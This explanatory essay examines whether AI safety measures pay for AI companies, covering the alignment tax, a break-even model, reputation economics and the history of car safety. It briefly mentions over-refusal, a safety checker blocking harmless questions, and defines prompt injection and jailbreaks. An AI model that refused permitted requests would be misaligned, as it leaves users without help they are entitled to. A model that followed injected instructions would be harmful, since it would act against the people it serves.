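# Safety and Reliability as a Source of Competitive Advantage in the AI Industry

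## What safety can cost and earn an AI company

Safety, for an AI company, means keeping its systems from harming users, third parties or society. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, screen what people type into them and sometimes hold a product back. These measures cost money, but some may also earn or save it, because a bank or a hospital may pay more for a system it can trust, and because accidents are expensive. Whether safety gives a company an edge over its competitors depends on whether these gains exceed the costs, which varies with the kind of safety and the kind of customer.

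Much of the debate concerns the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Anthropic comes up more than the others because of its history. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) recounts how the company's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety, and then found themselves running one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world.

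### Four things sold as safety

Vendors use the one word for at least four different things, and a failure of each hurts different people.

*Reliable output* is the most ordinary of the four. A reliable system does its task correctly and without interruption, and it rarely hallucinates (presents a false statement as fact). When a system fails, the customer who bought it usually bears the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking. The traveller may lose money too, but blames the agency, whose reputation suffers.

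*Security and data protection* concern attackers, who may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model then reads and follows (a prompt injection), or use prompts that get around the model's restrictions (a jailbreak). A leak of the customer's trade secrets harms the customer, while a leak of patients' files or account holders' records harms identifiable third parties. They can complain to a regulator or sue, so the customer may still bear a good part of the cost.

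*Avoidance of harmful content* means not producing hate speech, abuse and similar content. Such content harms the people who read it or are targeted by it, and it embarrasses the company whose name is on the chatbot. People disagree far more about what is harmful than about what is false, and some users want output that others object to. Avoiding such content can therefore drive customers away as well as attract them.

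*Prevention of catastrophic misuse or loss of control* means stopping a model from, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control. Society bears the harm, since most of the victims would never have dealt with the company. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people outside the sale and so is not included in the price. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

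One measure can serve several of these purposes. Anthropic runs separate models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. Kahn writes that many of its business customers feel this and similar work makes it harder to push Claude into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bank that pays for such screening to protect its secrets also helps fund the bioweapon screening, whether or not it cares about that risk.

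### Who pays whom

A provider develops a model and sells access to it. A deployer, such as the travel agency, uses the provider's model in its own work or products. A consumer uses the finished product. Sometimes one company is both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

Deployers usually pay by subscription or by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Their software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive says that most of the company's revenue comes this way or from firms that build its models into their own products. Consumers pay a monthly subscription or nothing. When they pay nothing, the provider has to earn money another way, often through advertising.

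In Tsoy's model, the provider's profit is its access fees minus the cost of running the AI system and its safety spending. The deployer's profit is its sales minus its production costs, access fee, safety spending and the cost of safety accidents. In the basic version, only the deployer bears accident costs, because the provider does not fully control how a deployer uses the AI system and outsiders find it hard to hold the provider responsible. The provider can still profit from safety, since a deployer that expects fewer accidents will agree to a higher fee. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk.

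### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term *alignment tax* for what a company gives up in performance, computing, time or sales to make a model safe, compared with an otherwise equal model. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, and the tax can in principle lie anywhere between them. At one extreme, a company loses nothing by making the system safe, so it has no reason to release an unsafe one. At the other, the safe system loses all its performance.

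*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the period just after ChatGPT's release, divides the cost of safety into lost performance, development expense (researchers' time, computing, payments to people who rate the model's answers) and delay before release. Lost performance is the hardest to express in money, and the essay proposes measuring it by the extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old level. If the model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, running it costs twice as much, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks, the essay puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra attempts, as in the first case, gives 30%. At 30%, a company that spends $10 million a year on running its model would pay an extra $3 million.

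The tax can also be negative. According to the same essay, raw models were hard to use because they had not been trained to help, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model of similar size that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to follow instructions.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from the company behind the research assistant Elicit, uses "tax" differently, to mean an investment in alignment that a company expects to lower its profit over the next 3 to 12 months, after counting whatever the investment brings in. A "windfall" is an investment that the company expects to raise profit over that period. By this definition, an expensive measure is still a windfall if it is expected to bring in more than it costs. The short horizon also makes some sound investments count as taxes. For example, spending on a reputation that takes three years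 to build looks like a pure loss in the first year.

### The break-even condition

A safety measure pays when the added margin, added sales, avoided losses and cheaper capital exceed its direct cost plus the sales it forgoes. In symbols:

$$M + S + A + K > C + F$$

Each term is an amount of money over the same period, compared with the same company without the measure. *M* is the extra margin per customer times the number of customers. *S* is the profit from customers who would not have bought without the measure. *A* is the reduction in expected losses from accidents, and *K* is the saving on interest or on the return that investors demand. *C* is the direct cost of staff and computing, and *F* is the profit lost because the measure prevents or delays sales. *C* and *F* together are the alignment tax in money.

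The avoided losses need a formula of their own:

$$A = s \times (p_0 - p_1) \times H$$

Here *H* is the total harm an accident would cause, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the accident before and after the measure, and *s* is the share of the harm the company pays for. The four meanings of safety differ mainly in *s*. A company that must compensate its customer for a wrong answer may bear nearly the whole loss. In a catastrophe, a company cannot lose more than it owns, so *s* shrinks as *H* grows, and any harm beyond the company's worth adds nothing to *A*.

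A provider can also count the same saving twice. In a sales sheet for business customers, Anthropic promises that its safety measures mean "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines." Those savings go mostly to the customer. Anthropic gains from them only if the customer pays more or buys because of them, and that gain counts as part of *M* or *S*.

A term on the left can also be negative. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. That would make *K* negative. On the other side, *F* can include a very large customer. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous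 weapons, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan recounts.

Whether a safety measure pays off can depend heavily on the buyer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two vendors are each considering a checking step, costing $2 million a year, in which a second model reads every answer before it goes out and blocks the doubtful ones. Each vendor has annual sales of $20 million and a 60% margin. One serves 40 banks at $500,000 each, and the other serves 200,000 consumers at $100 each.

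The bank vendor can charge $25,000 more per contract. It gains three banks that would otherwise have turned it down and loses one because the checks slow the system. The annual chance of a serious error falls from 4% to 1%, and such an error would cost the vendor $30 million in compensation and lost contracts. Its lender charges it $100,000 a year less.

The consumer app gets the same reduction in risk and the same cheaper loan, but an error would cost it only $5 million because its users are scattered and their claims are small. It cannot raise its price. Two thousand people join because the answers are safer, but 10,000 leave because the checker blocks answers to harmless questions (over-refusal).

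| Invented figures, $ million a year | Bank-facing vendor | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Added margin (*M*) | 1.05 | 0 |
| Added sales (*S*) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Avoided losses (*A*) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Cheaper capital (*K*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Direct cost (*C*) | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Forgone sales (*F*) | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| **Net result** | **+0.65** | **−2.23** |

The two vendors pay almost the same alignment tax, $2.3 million and $2.6 million. Nearly all the difference in their results comes from what they get in return. Even if the app lost no subscribers, it would be $1.63 million worse off. The bank vendor's gain depends on the measure having won the three new banks. If they would have bought anyway, *S* would be zero and the vendor would lose $250,000 on the measure.

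### Two positions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that customers buy safety as a product feature. He told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large businesses, which "value trust and reliability." He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making facts up. The reasoning is that research into making a model follow human intentions, and into why it produces the outputs it does, also yields a model that follows a customer's instructions. Amodei also says that companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive, whereas selling to businesses brings the vendor's safety incentives closer to the buyer's.

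Anthropic's sales fit this account. By December 2025 the company said it had more than 300,000 business customers. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, had pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn also reports that Claude was winning business largely because it outperformed its rivals at the tasks companies cared about, above all coding. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for one product because of the quality of its code. *S* should include only the sales that safety itself brought in, and their number can't be determined from Anthropic's overall growth.

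The opposing view is that investing in safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a market in which several companies have roughly equal models. If one company makes its model safer and the model loses some ability that certain customers need, those customers move to a competitor that did not make the change. Customers who buy through an API can switch easily, so even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in the long run. A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers and every day of delay forgoes revenue.

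If that is right, companies can either find a way to get the tax borne, for instance by coordinating so that a whole group bears it, or reduce it, a distinction that EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits to Christiano. Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 suggests that the company feels the pressure. In September, after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, it was weighing the release of a model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that at the end of November the company accepted a six-week delay to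 its next model, a delay Amodei called "very substantial," and that he also asked Congress for AI rules. If such rules bound every lab, a careful lab would not have to bear the tax alone.

The two camps are partly talking about different harms. Amodei's commercial examples are mostly failures that hurt the buyer, such as made-up facts and ignored instructions, which buyers have good reason to pay to avoid. The argument that safety imposes a heavy cost on a company is strongest where the benefit goes to people outside the sale. The extent to which preventing the first kind of harm also prevents the second remains in dispute. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) noted that alignment work matters both commercially and for safety, but they did not assume that the two would automatically overlap. They advised governments and other public-interest bodies to support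 specifically the work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

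## Why firms invest in quality that buyers cannot see

A safety measure can help a company charge more or win more customers only if buyers believe the product is safer. Buyers of AI often cannot check this, and buyers of used cars, medicines and legal advice have the same problem. Since 1970, economists have worked out when such markets reward quality anyway.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using the example of used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons" in American slang). Owners learn over time whether their cars are good, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

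In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both better off. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car is worth less to buyers than it costs, so nobody trades. The cost of dishonesty therefore includes the honest sales that never happen, as well as what cheated buyers lose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called Akerlof's article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information when it explained why he had shared that year's economics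 prize.

The owner of a used car cannot change its quality, but an AI company decides how careful to be. If care brings no higher price, the company has a reason to spend less on it. Akerlof also notes that where buyers judge each seller by the average of a group, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group. If hospitals form one opinion of "AI diagnosis", a vendor that makes its product safer also raises confidence in its competitors' products and keeps little of the gain.

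### What buyers can learn, and when

How bad the problem is depends on when buyers find out what they have bought. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a car owner may never know whether a repair the mechanic recommended was necessary.

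An AI model has qualities of all three kinds. A company can look up the price per token before it signs. After a few weeks it knows how often the model misreads its invoices. The company may never learn whether the provider looked for weaknesses that no attacker has yet used.

Whether an error is noticed also depends on the user. When a model writes code that calls a nonexistent function, the program fails and the programmer notices within minutes, so accuracy is an experience quality for the programmer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may never learn that the answer was wrong, which makes accuracy a credence quality for that person.

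### The reputation condition

For experience goods, the usual remedy is reputation, because a seller that cheats loses its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is strong enough to prevent cheating. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers care only about money, and that buyers tell one another everything, so a firm caught cheating once can never again sell any product as high-quality.

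Even this harsh punishment may not keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. The price must be high enough above cost to make those customers worth keeping. Klein and Leffler compare this margin, the quality premium, to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment.

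The size of the premium follows from a short calculation. Let *c*<sub>H</sub> be the cost of supplying a careful product for one period and *c*<sub>L</sub> the cost of a careless one that looks the same. Let *m* be the premium per period, *r* the interest rate per period, and *q* the chance per period that customers discover the cheating and leave. A firm that cuts corners for one period saves *c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub> immediately. With probability *q* it then loses *m* in every later period, and a payment of *m* in every later period is worth *m*/*r* today. The firm stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

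$$q \times \frac{m}{r} \ge c_H - c_L$$

$$m \ge \frac{r(c_H - c_L)}{q}$$

A firm that planned to keep cutting corners until someone caught it would face the same condition.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives the premium for the case where buyers always notice a cut in quality after one period, then shows that a chance that they won't notice has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The premiums below assume an interest rate of 10% a year and a saving of 10 from cutting quality.

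| Chance per year that customers find out | Average wait until they do | Premium needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 1 |
| 50% | 2 years | 2 |
| 5% | 20 years | 20 |
| 1% | 100 years | 100 |

A delay in discovering a flaw raises the premium even when discovery is certain. In Shapiro's version with a fixed lag, a flaw that always surfaces after five years requires a premium of about 6.1.

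A new firm must earn its reputation before it can charge these premiums. Until buyers learn the quality of its product, they will pay only the price of a careless one. If they notice quality after one year, the newcomer loses 10 in that year and then earns 1 a year, and those later earnings have a present value of exactly 10 at the start. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) accordingly describes the premium as both a guard against cheating and a return on the investment in reputation. If buyers have a 5% chance each year of discovering a product's quality, whether good or bad, a careful newcomer would lose 10 a year for 20 years on average before they recognised its quality, and few investors would wait that long.

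### Hallucinations and hidden flaws

In AI, the condition implies different prices for two kinds of safety work. Suppose that a careful service costs 100 a year per customer, and that a provider could save 10 by doing less to prevent hallucinations. If customers always notice within the year, a price of 101 is enough to deter the provider from cutting back. Suppose instead that the provider could save 10 by not searching for hidden flaws, such as an unused route for attackers or a dangerous behavior that appears only in rare situations. If customers have a 5% chance a year of finding out, the price must be 120.

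A careless competitor can supply what looks like the same service for 90. Klein and Leffler argue that buyers will distrust the low price because they know that nobody charging it has a reason to be careful. Buyers need not understand the theory, since they can learn rough rules from experience, such as that vendors with a lot to lose seldom cheat. This is plausible for flaws that show up often. But when a flaw surfaces once in 20 years, buyers have little experience to learn from, and the vendor charging 120 may just look expensive.

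Having more customers can reduce the problem. Much hidden safety work, such as testing a model before release, costs about the same however many people use the model. If a lab could save $10 million a year by skipping such tests, with a 5% chance a year of discovery, it needs $20 million a year in premiums to make testing worthwhile. That is $200,000 per customer with 100 customers, but only $2,000 with 10,000. Large providers can therefore afford hidden quality more easily than small ones. Klein and Leffler find a related advantage for firms with many products: if customers who feel cheated on one product stop buying the others too, cheating on any product puts sales of the whole range at risk.

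### Signals, warranties and certificates

A careful company that does not want to wait to build a reputation can try to prove its quality in other ways. One is a signal, an action that costs a good seller less than a bad one. Michael Spence developed the theory, using education as his main example. If more capable people find it easier to get a degree, employers can learn something about applicants' ability from the degree even if the courses taught nothing useful.

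An AI company could send such a signal by paying outsiders for every serious flaw they find. Suppose a vendor offers $100,000 per flaw and gains $1 million a year in profit if buyers think it is careful. If its model has two flaws that outsiders can find, the offer costs it $200,000. A careless competitor with 40 such flaws would have to pay $4 million, so it would not copy the offer. Buyers can therefore infer that a vendor making the offer has few such flaws. The signal covers only flaws that outsiders can find.

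Advertising can also act as a signal in Klein and Leffler's account. Buyers learn little about a product from a famous actor's endorsement, but the company cannot recover the money it spent on it. The spending makes sense only if the company expects to earn premiums for years, which it would risk losing by cheating. Rasmusen and Perri, however, find in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* that such spending has no value if the temptation to cut corners is the only problem. It becomes useful when firms also differ in their costs and buyers cannot tell which firms have low ones.

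With a warranty, the seller promises to pay if the product fails, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Because this promise costs a reliable seller less than an unreliable one, it also signals reliability. Shapiro points out, however, that a washing machine may come with a one-year guarantee although the buyer expects it to last ten years, so for nine years poor quality costs the seller nothing directly. A warranty also requires someone to establish that the product failed and why. That is feasible when an AI service goes offline, but much harder when a model gives slightly biased advice or an attacker uses a weakness that either the customer or the provider could have closed.

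Certification brings in a third party that can see more than the buyer can. A good inspector raises *q*, the chance of discovery in the reputation condition. If a yearly audit raises that chance from 5% to 50%, and customers hear the result, the premium needed for a saving of 10 falls from 20 to 2. Vendor and customer together gain as long as the audit costs less than 18 per customer. But the certificate is worth only as much as the inspector's judgment. Akerlof observes that talented pupils of an unreliable school suffer because employers do not trust its grades, and a careful AI company would suffer in the same way from an auditor that passes everyone. Later sections cover which certificates AI buyers demand.

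*Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) finds that customers gain only when checking an expert's advice has a moderate cost. In its model, an expert sets prices, diagnoses a customer's problem and recommends a treatment, and the customer can pay to verify the recommendation. If verification costs too much, customers protect themselves by rejecting some recommendations, including good ones. If it is free, the expert's recommendations become fully credible, and the expert charges customers everything the treatment is worth to them.

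### Why good firms should disclose their quality

In theory, a company that already has proof of its quality should publish it, and so should nearly all its competitors. Suppose ten vendors have safety scores from 1 to 10, each can publish its score at no cost, and nobody can fake one. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so vendors scoring 6 or more do better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent vendor scores 5 or less, 3 on average, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. By the same reasoning, the vendor with a 3 publishes next, and then the vendor with a 2. Only the worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, because buyers can already infer its score from its silence.

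This reasoning fails if buyers cannot verify the scores, because the worst vendor can then claim a 10 as easily as the best. It also fails if the scores are not comparable. If one vendor reports how many jailbreaks its model resisted and another reports how rarely its model hallucinated, each on its own test, buyers cannot rank the two. They also cannot conclude much from a missing score, because each vendor can say that it measures something else.

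Another excuse for silence is that a vendor has never run the test. Suppose that half of all vendors have never run it, that they are no better or worse on average than the rest, and that buyers cannot tell them from vendors that ran it and kept quiet. Vendors that know they score 4 or less will then stay silent, because buyers expect the average silent vendor to score about 4.6. A vendor that expects a poor result may also choose not to run the test. Requiring every vendor to run the same test and publish the result would remove both excuses, but only for what the test measures.

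### Markets, liability and regulation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this kind of economics to AI companies. By responsible development they mean keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would find tolerable, which includes testing systems, delaying them if necessary and abandoning some projects. They begin with the favorable case, in which both the company and its buyers know how safe its product is. Buyers will then avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it. An accident will damage the company's reputation and may lead to lawsuits and burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good financial reasons to be careful.

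Liability and regulation can partly make up for buyers' lack of information. Liability makes a company pay after an accident, and regulation can require precautions before one. Shapiro shows that regulation also affects the reputation condition, because a legal minimum raises the cost of the worst product a firm can sell, so the firm saves less by cutting corners. In the earlier example, if the law requires measures that account for 6 of the 10 saved by cutting corners, the saving falls to 4 and the premium for hidden quality falls from 20 to 8. Buyers who want high quality then pay less for the assurance. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, show that buyers may not get this benefit when unexpected costs lead some firms to cheat.

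Askell and her co-authors doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. Companies may not know how safe their own systems are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. The reputation condition deters only firms that know they are cutting corners, not those that wrongly believe they have done enough. Regulators with poor information may set rules that are too strict or too lax, and companies can avoid rules by moving to another country.

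Many victims are also not customers. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting crime, the accused suffer rather than the court. Customers may not leave over harm to outsiders even when everyone knows about it, so *q* can be low for such harm. A later section covers catastrophes, which are the extreme case.

Competition can weaken the incentives further. If the first company to develop a system gains the most, each company has a reason to spend less time on safety, and when one does, the others fall behind unless they do the same. All may end up with riskier products and roughly the same competitive positions. Askell and colleagues ask why this does not happen with medicines, where speed is also valuable. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make pharmaceutical companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. They also acknowledge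 that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since late entrants often do better in other industries.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

The favorable case relies on repeat custom, informed buyers and a long horizon. Repeat custom is the easiest of these to find, since businesses that buy through an API can reconsider every month. Being able to leave each month helps a great deal with faults that customers notice. At 10% interest a year, or about 0.8% a month, a monthly saving of 10 requires a monthly premium of only 0.08 if customers always notice within the month. Being able to leave hardly helps with hidden flaws, because customers who never learn of a flaw have no reason to go. A 5% chance of discovery per year is only about 0.4% per month, so *r* and *q* shrink together and the premium stays at about 19.

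A bank can run an AI model on its own documents and count the errors, but it cannot easily find out how the model would behave in a situation that has never arisen. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) shows why this difference matters. The paper considers a market in which sellers choose their quality, prices are fixed, and each buyer gets an imperfect signal of every seller's quality. Adding sellers leads to better quality or more trade, because a low-quality seller is less likely to look like the best option when it has more competitors. But if the signals are too unreliable, no trade takes place, however many sellers compete. Competition between AI companies could therefore improve reliability, which customers can measure, without improving the qualities they cannot measure.

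The assumption about the horizon is the most doubtful of the three. Klein and Leffler show that reputation fails completely if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale. The firm has no reason to be careful in its last period, so buyers will not pay for care then. That removes the reason to be careful in the period before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end is less destructive, but it still raises the premium buyers must pay to keep the firm honest. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a new technology or competitor makes a provider's reputation worthless. The premium needed to deter a provider from cheating to save 10 rises from 1 to 5.7 if customers always notice cheating, and from 20 to 114 if they have a 5% chance of noticing.

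Growth has the opposite effect, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose. If the provider is certain to survive and its premium income grows by 5% a year, the premium it needs today falls from 1 to about 0.5 for faults that customers always notice, and from 20 to about 9.5 for hidden ones. AI companies have reason to expect both growth and upheaval. A lab that expects decades of expanding sales has much to lose from a scandal. But if its managers believe that survival depends on the next breakthrough, they may care more about reaching it first than about what customers will think in ten years.

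## Whether safety has paid in cars, aviation and cloud computing

Long before AI companies did, carmakers, airlines and software companies had to sell qualities that buyers could not see. Decades of their sales figures and share prices give mixed evidence on whether safety pays. Safety raised car sales once buyers could compare crash-test results, but airlines have rarely competed on it, and cloud companies have kept most of their customers after serious security failures.

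### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

For decades American carmakers repeated that "safety doesn't sell", and they usually cited Ford as evidence. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US road safety agency, describes how Ford launched its 1956 cars with what it called Lifeguard design. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way in a collision and a safer mirror were standard. Buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for $25, or padding alone for $16. Ford did not dare to make belts standard. At $5 a belt and five belts a car, equipping 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, and Nash Motors had found that owners hardly used the belts it put in 40,000 cars in 1949.

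Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and devoted a third of it to safety. Chevrolet had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own, and that winter Chevrolet pulled ahead. In late January Ford's management ordered a return to styling and performance. The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, states the conventional view that promoting safety did not increase car sales.

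Ronan disagrees. The whole industry had a poor year, but Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, while the share of General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's parent, stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts (11% by another count), whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month had to make 1,000 a day. Critics of the industry say instead that Ford retreated because GM pressed Ford's executives to stop reminding people of crashes. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) notes that the reasons are still in dispute.

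Ford's total sales don't show whether its safety campaign helped sell cars, because the campaign ran in the same year that its styling looked dated. Orders for the safety options are better evidence, since people paid for them. But Ford sold the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit only if they attracted people who would otherwise have bought another make. In a Ford questionnaire, 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car, though some of them might have bought a Ford anyway. Any advantage Ford gained was also short-lived, because GM began offering belts within months.

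Buyers who wanted a seat belt could not easily tell a good one from a bad one. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Carmakers offered some of the failed belts as options.

Volvo built its reputation for safety slowly and kept it. The Car Expert dates the company's best-known invention, the three-point seat belt, to 1959. Volvo let competitors use the patent, giving up exclusive sales of the belt, but it kept the credit. In a consumer survey on safety that Volvo Cars publicized in the early 2000s, it ranked ahead of Mercedes-Benz (21%) and BMW (8%). The business this reputation supported was modest, with 5.2% of the US premium market in 2011, according to S&P Global. Fortune (2024) reported that Volvo was telling investors "safety is our superpower" while its shares were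 at a record low and demand for electric cars was slowing. Its reputation for safety had won over many young families, but it could not make up for weakness elsewhere in the business.

### What crash-test ratings changed

Two organizations now test new cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, awards up to five stars under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers founded, grades each test from "poor" to "good" and gives the best cars a Top Safety Pick badge.

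McCartt and Wells interviewed 928 drivers for *Consumer survey about vehicle choice* (2010), and 86% called safety very important. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), dealers reported that sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41% in the week after it did well in a new crash test, and those of the Subaru Forester rose 14%. Sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell only 2%. These figures are self-reported, and weekly sales vary for many reasons. When NBC's *Dateline* had earlier broadcast IIHS crash tests, neither market shares nor stock prices moved.

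*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019 to estimate that the IIHS safety badge raised demand for a car model by 11%. For a typical model, that meant going from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. The IIHS regularly changes the results a car needs in its eight tests to earn the badge, so the same results may qualify one year and fall short in another. Any difference in sales between cars with the same results should therefore come from the badge. Part of the gain probably reflects extra advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the award.

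With sales at stake, carmakers redesigned their cars. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. The institute's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of cars earned a good rating at first, and virtually all did by 2023. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but careful people may also choose well-rated cars. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) estimates that drivers of cars with the badge were about 22% less likely to die because of their driving habits alone, so safer driving may explain some of the apparent benefit of good ratings.

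Carmakers also designed cars to do well on the specific test. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, with up to 13 inches more intrusion into the cabin than on the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. It later added a passenger-side test, and cars now do well on that too.

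Liu and colleagues found that car buyers respond to a simple safety badge but pay little attention to the detailed scores behind it. The badge hides large differences. By their estimate, cars without it had about 10 driver deaths per million vehicles each quarter and cars with it had 7.9, but the safest car had only 5.5. A carmaker that already has the badge gains little in sales from making its cars even safer. In their simulation, replacing the badge with a continuous score reduced deaths by 7.4%, or by 5.2% once prices had adjusted.

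Car buyers also pay for protection that endangers other people. A heavier car is safer for its own occupants, but earlier research cited by Duong and Scott found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other car by up to 47%. Both rating agencies leave weight out of their ratings. Including it would make the ratings more accurate about the buyer's own risk, but Duong and Scott calculate that buyers would then choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100-pound rise in the average weight of cars on the road. They put the immediate cost of the additional deaths at up to $215 million.

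### Seat belts, air bags and the law

Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay after Ford gave up its campaign led to 200,000 deaths. Ronan relies on Ford's estimate that belts would halve the 40,000 annual road deaths, and assumes that people would have worn them. Arnould and Grabowski (1981) report in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20% of occupants wore seat belts, years after new cars had to have them. Use rose substantially only after states began to fine people for not wearing them, starting with New York in 1984.

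The government also decided to require restraints that worked without the driver's help, either automatic belts or air bags. It dropped the requirement in 1981, before it took effect, and brought it back in 1984. Carmakers could choose between the two, and by the early 1990s they were increasingly choosing air bags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attribute this to buyers, who became more willing to pay for air bags as they learned from news reports and friends how well they had performed in real crashes. GM had sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, when hardly anyone had seen one work. The law set a minimum that no competitor could undercut, and buyers then paid for the better way of meeting it. Congress eventually made air bags compulsory.

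### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

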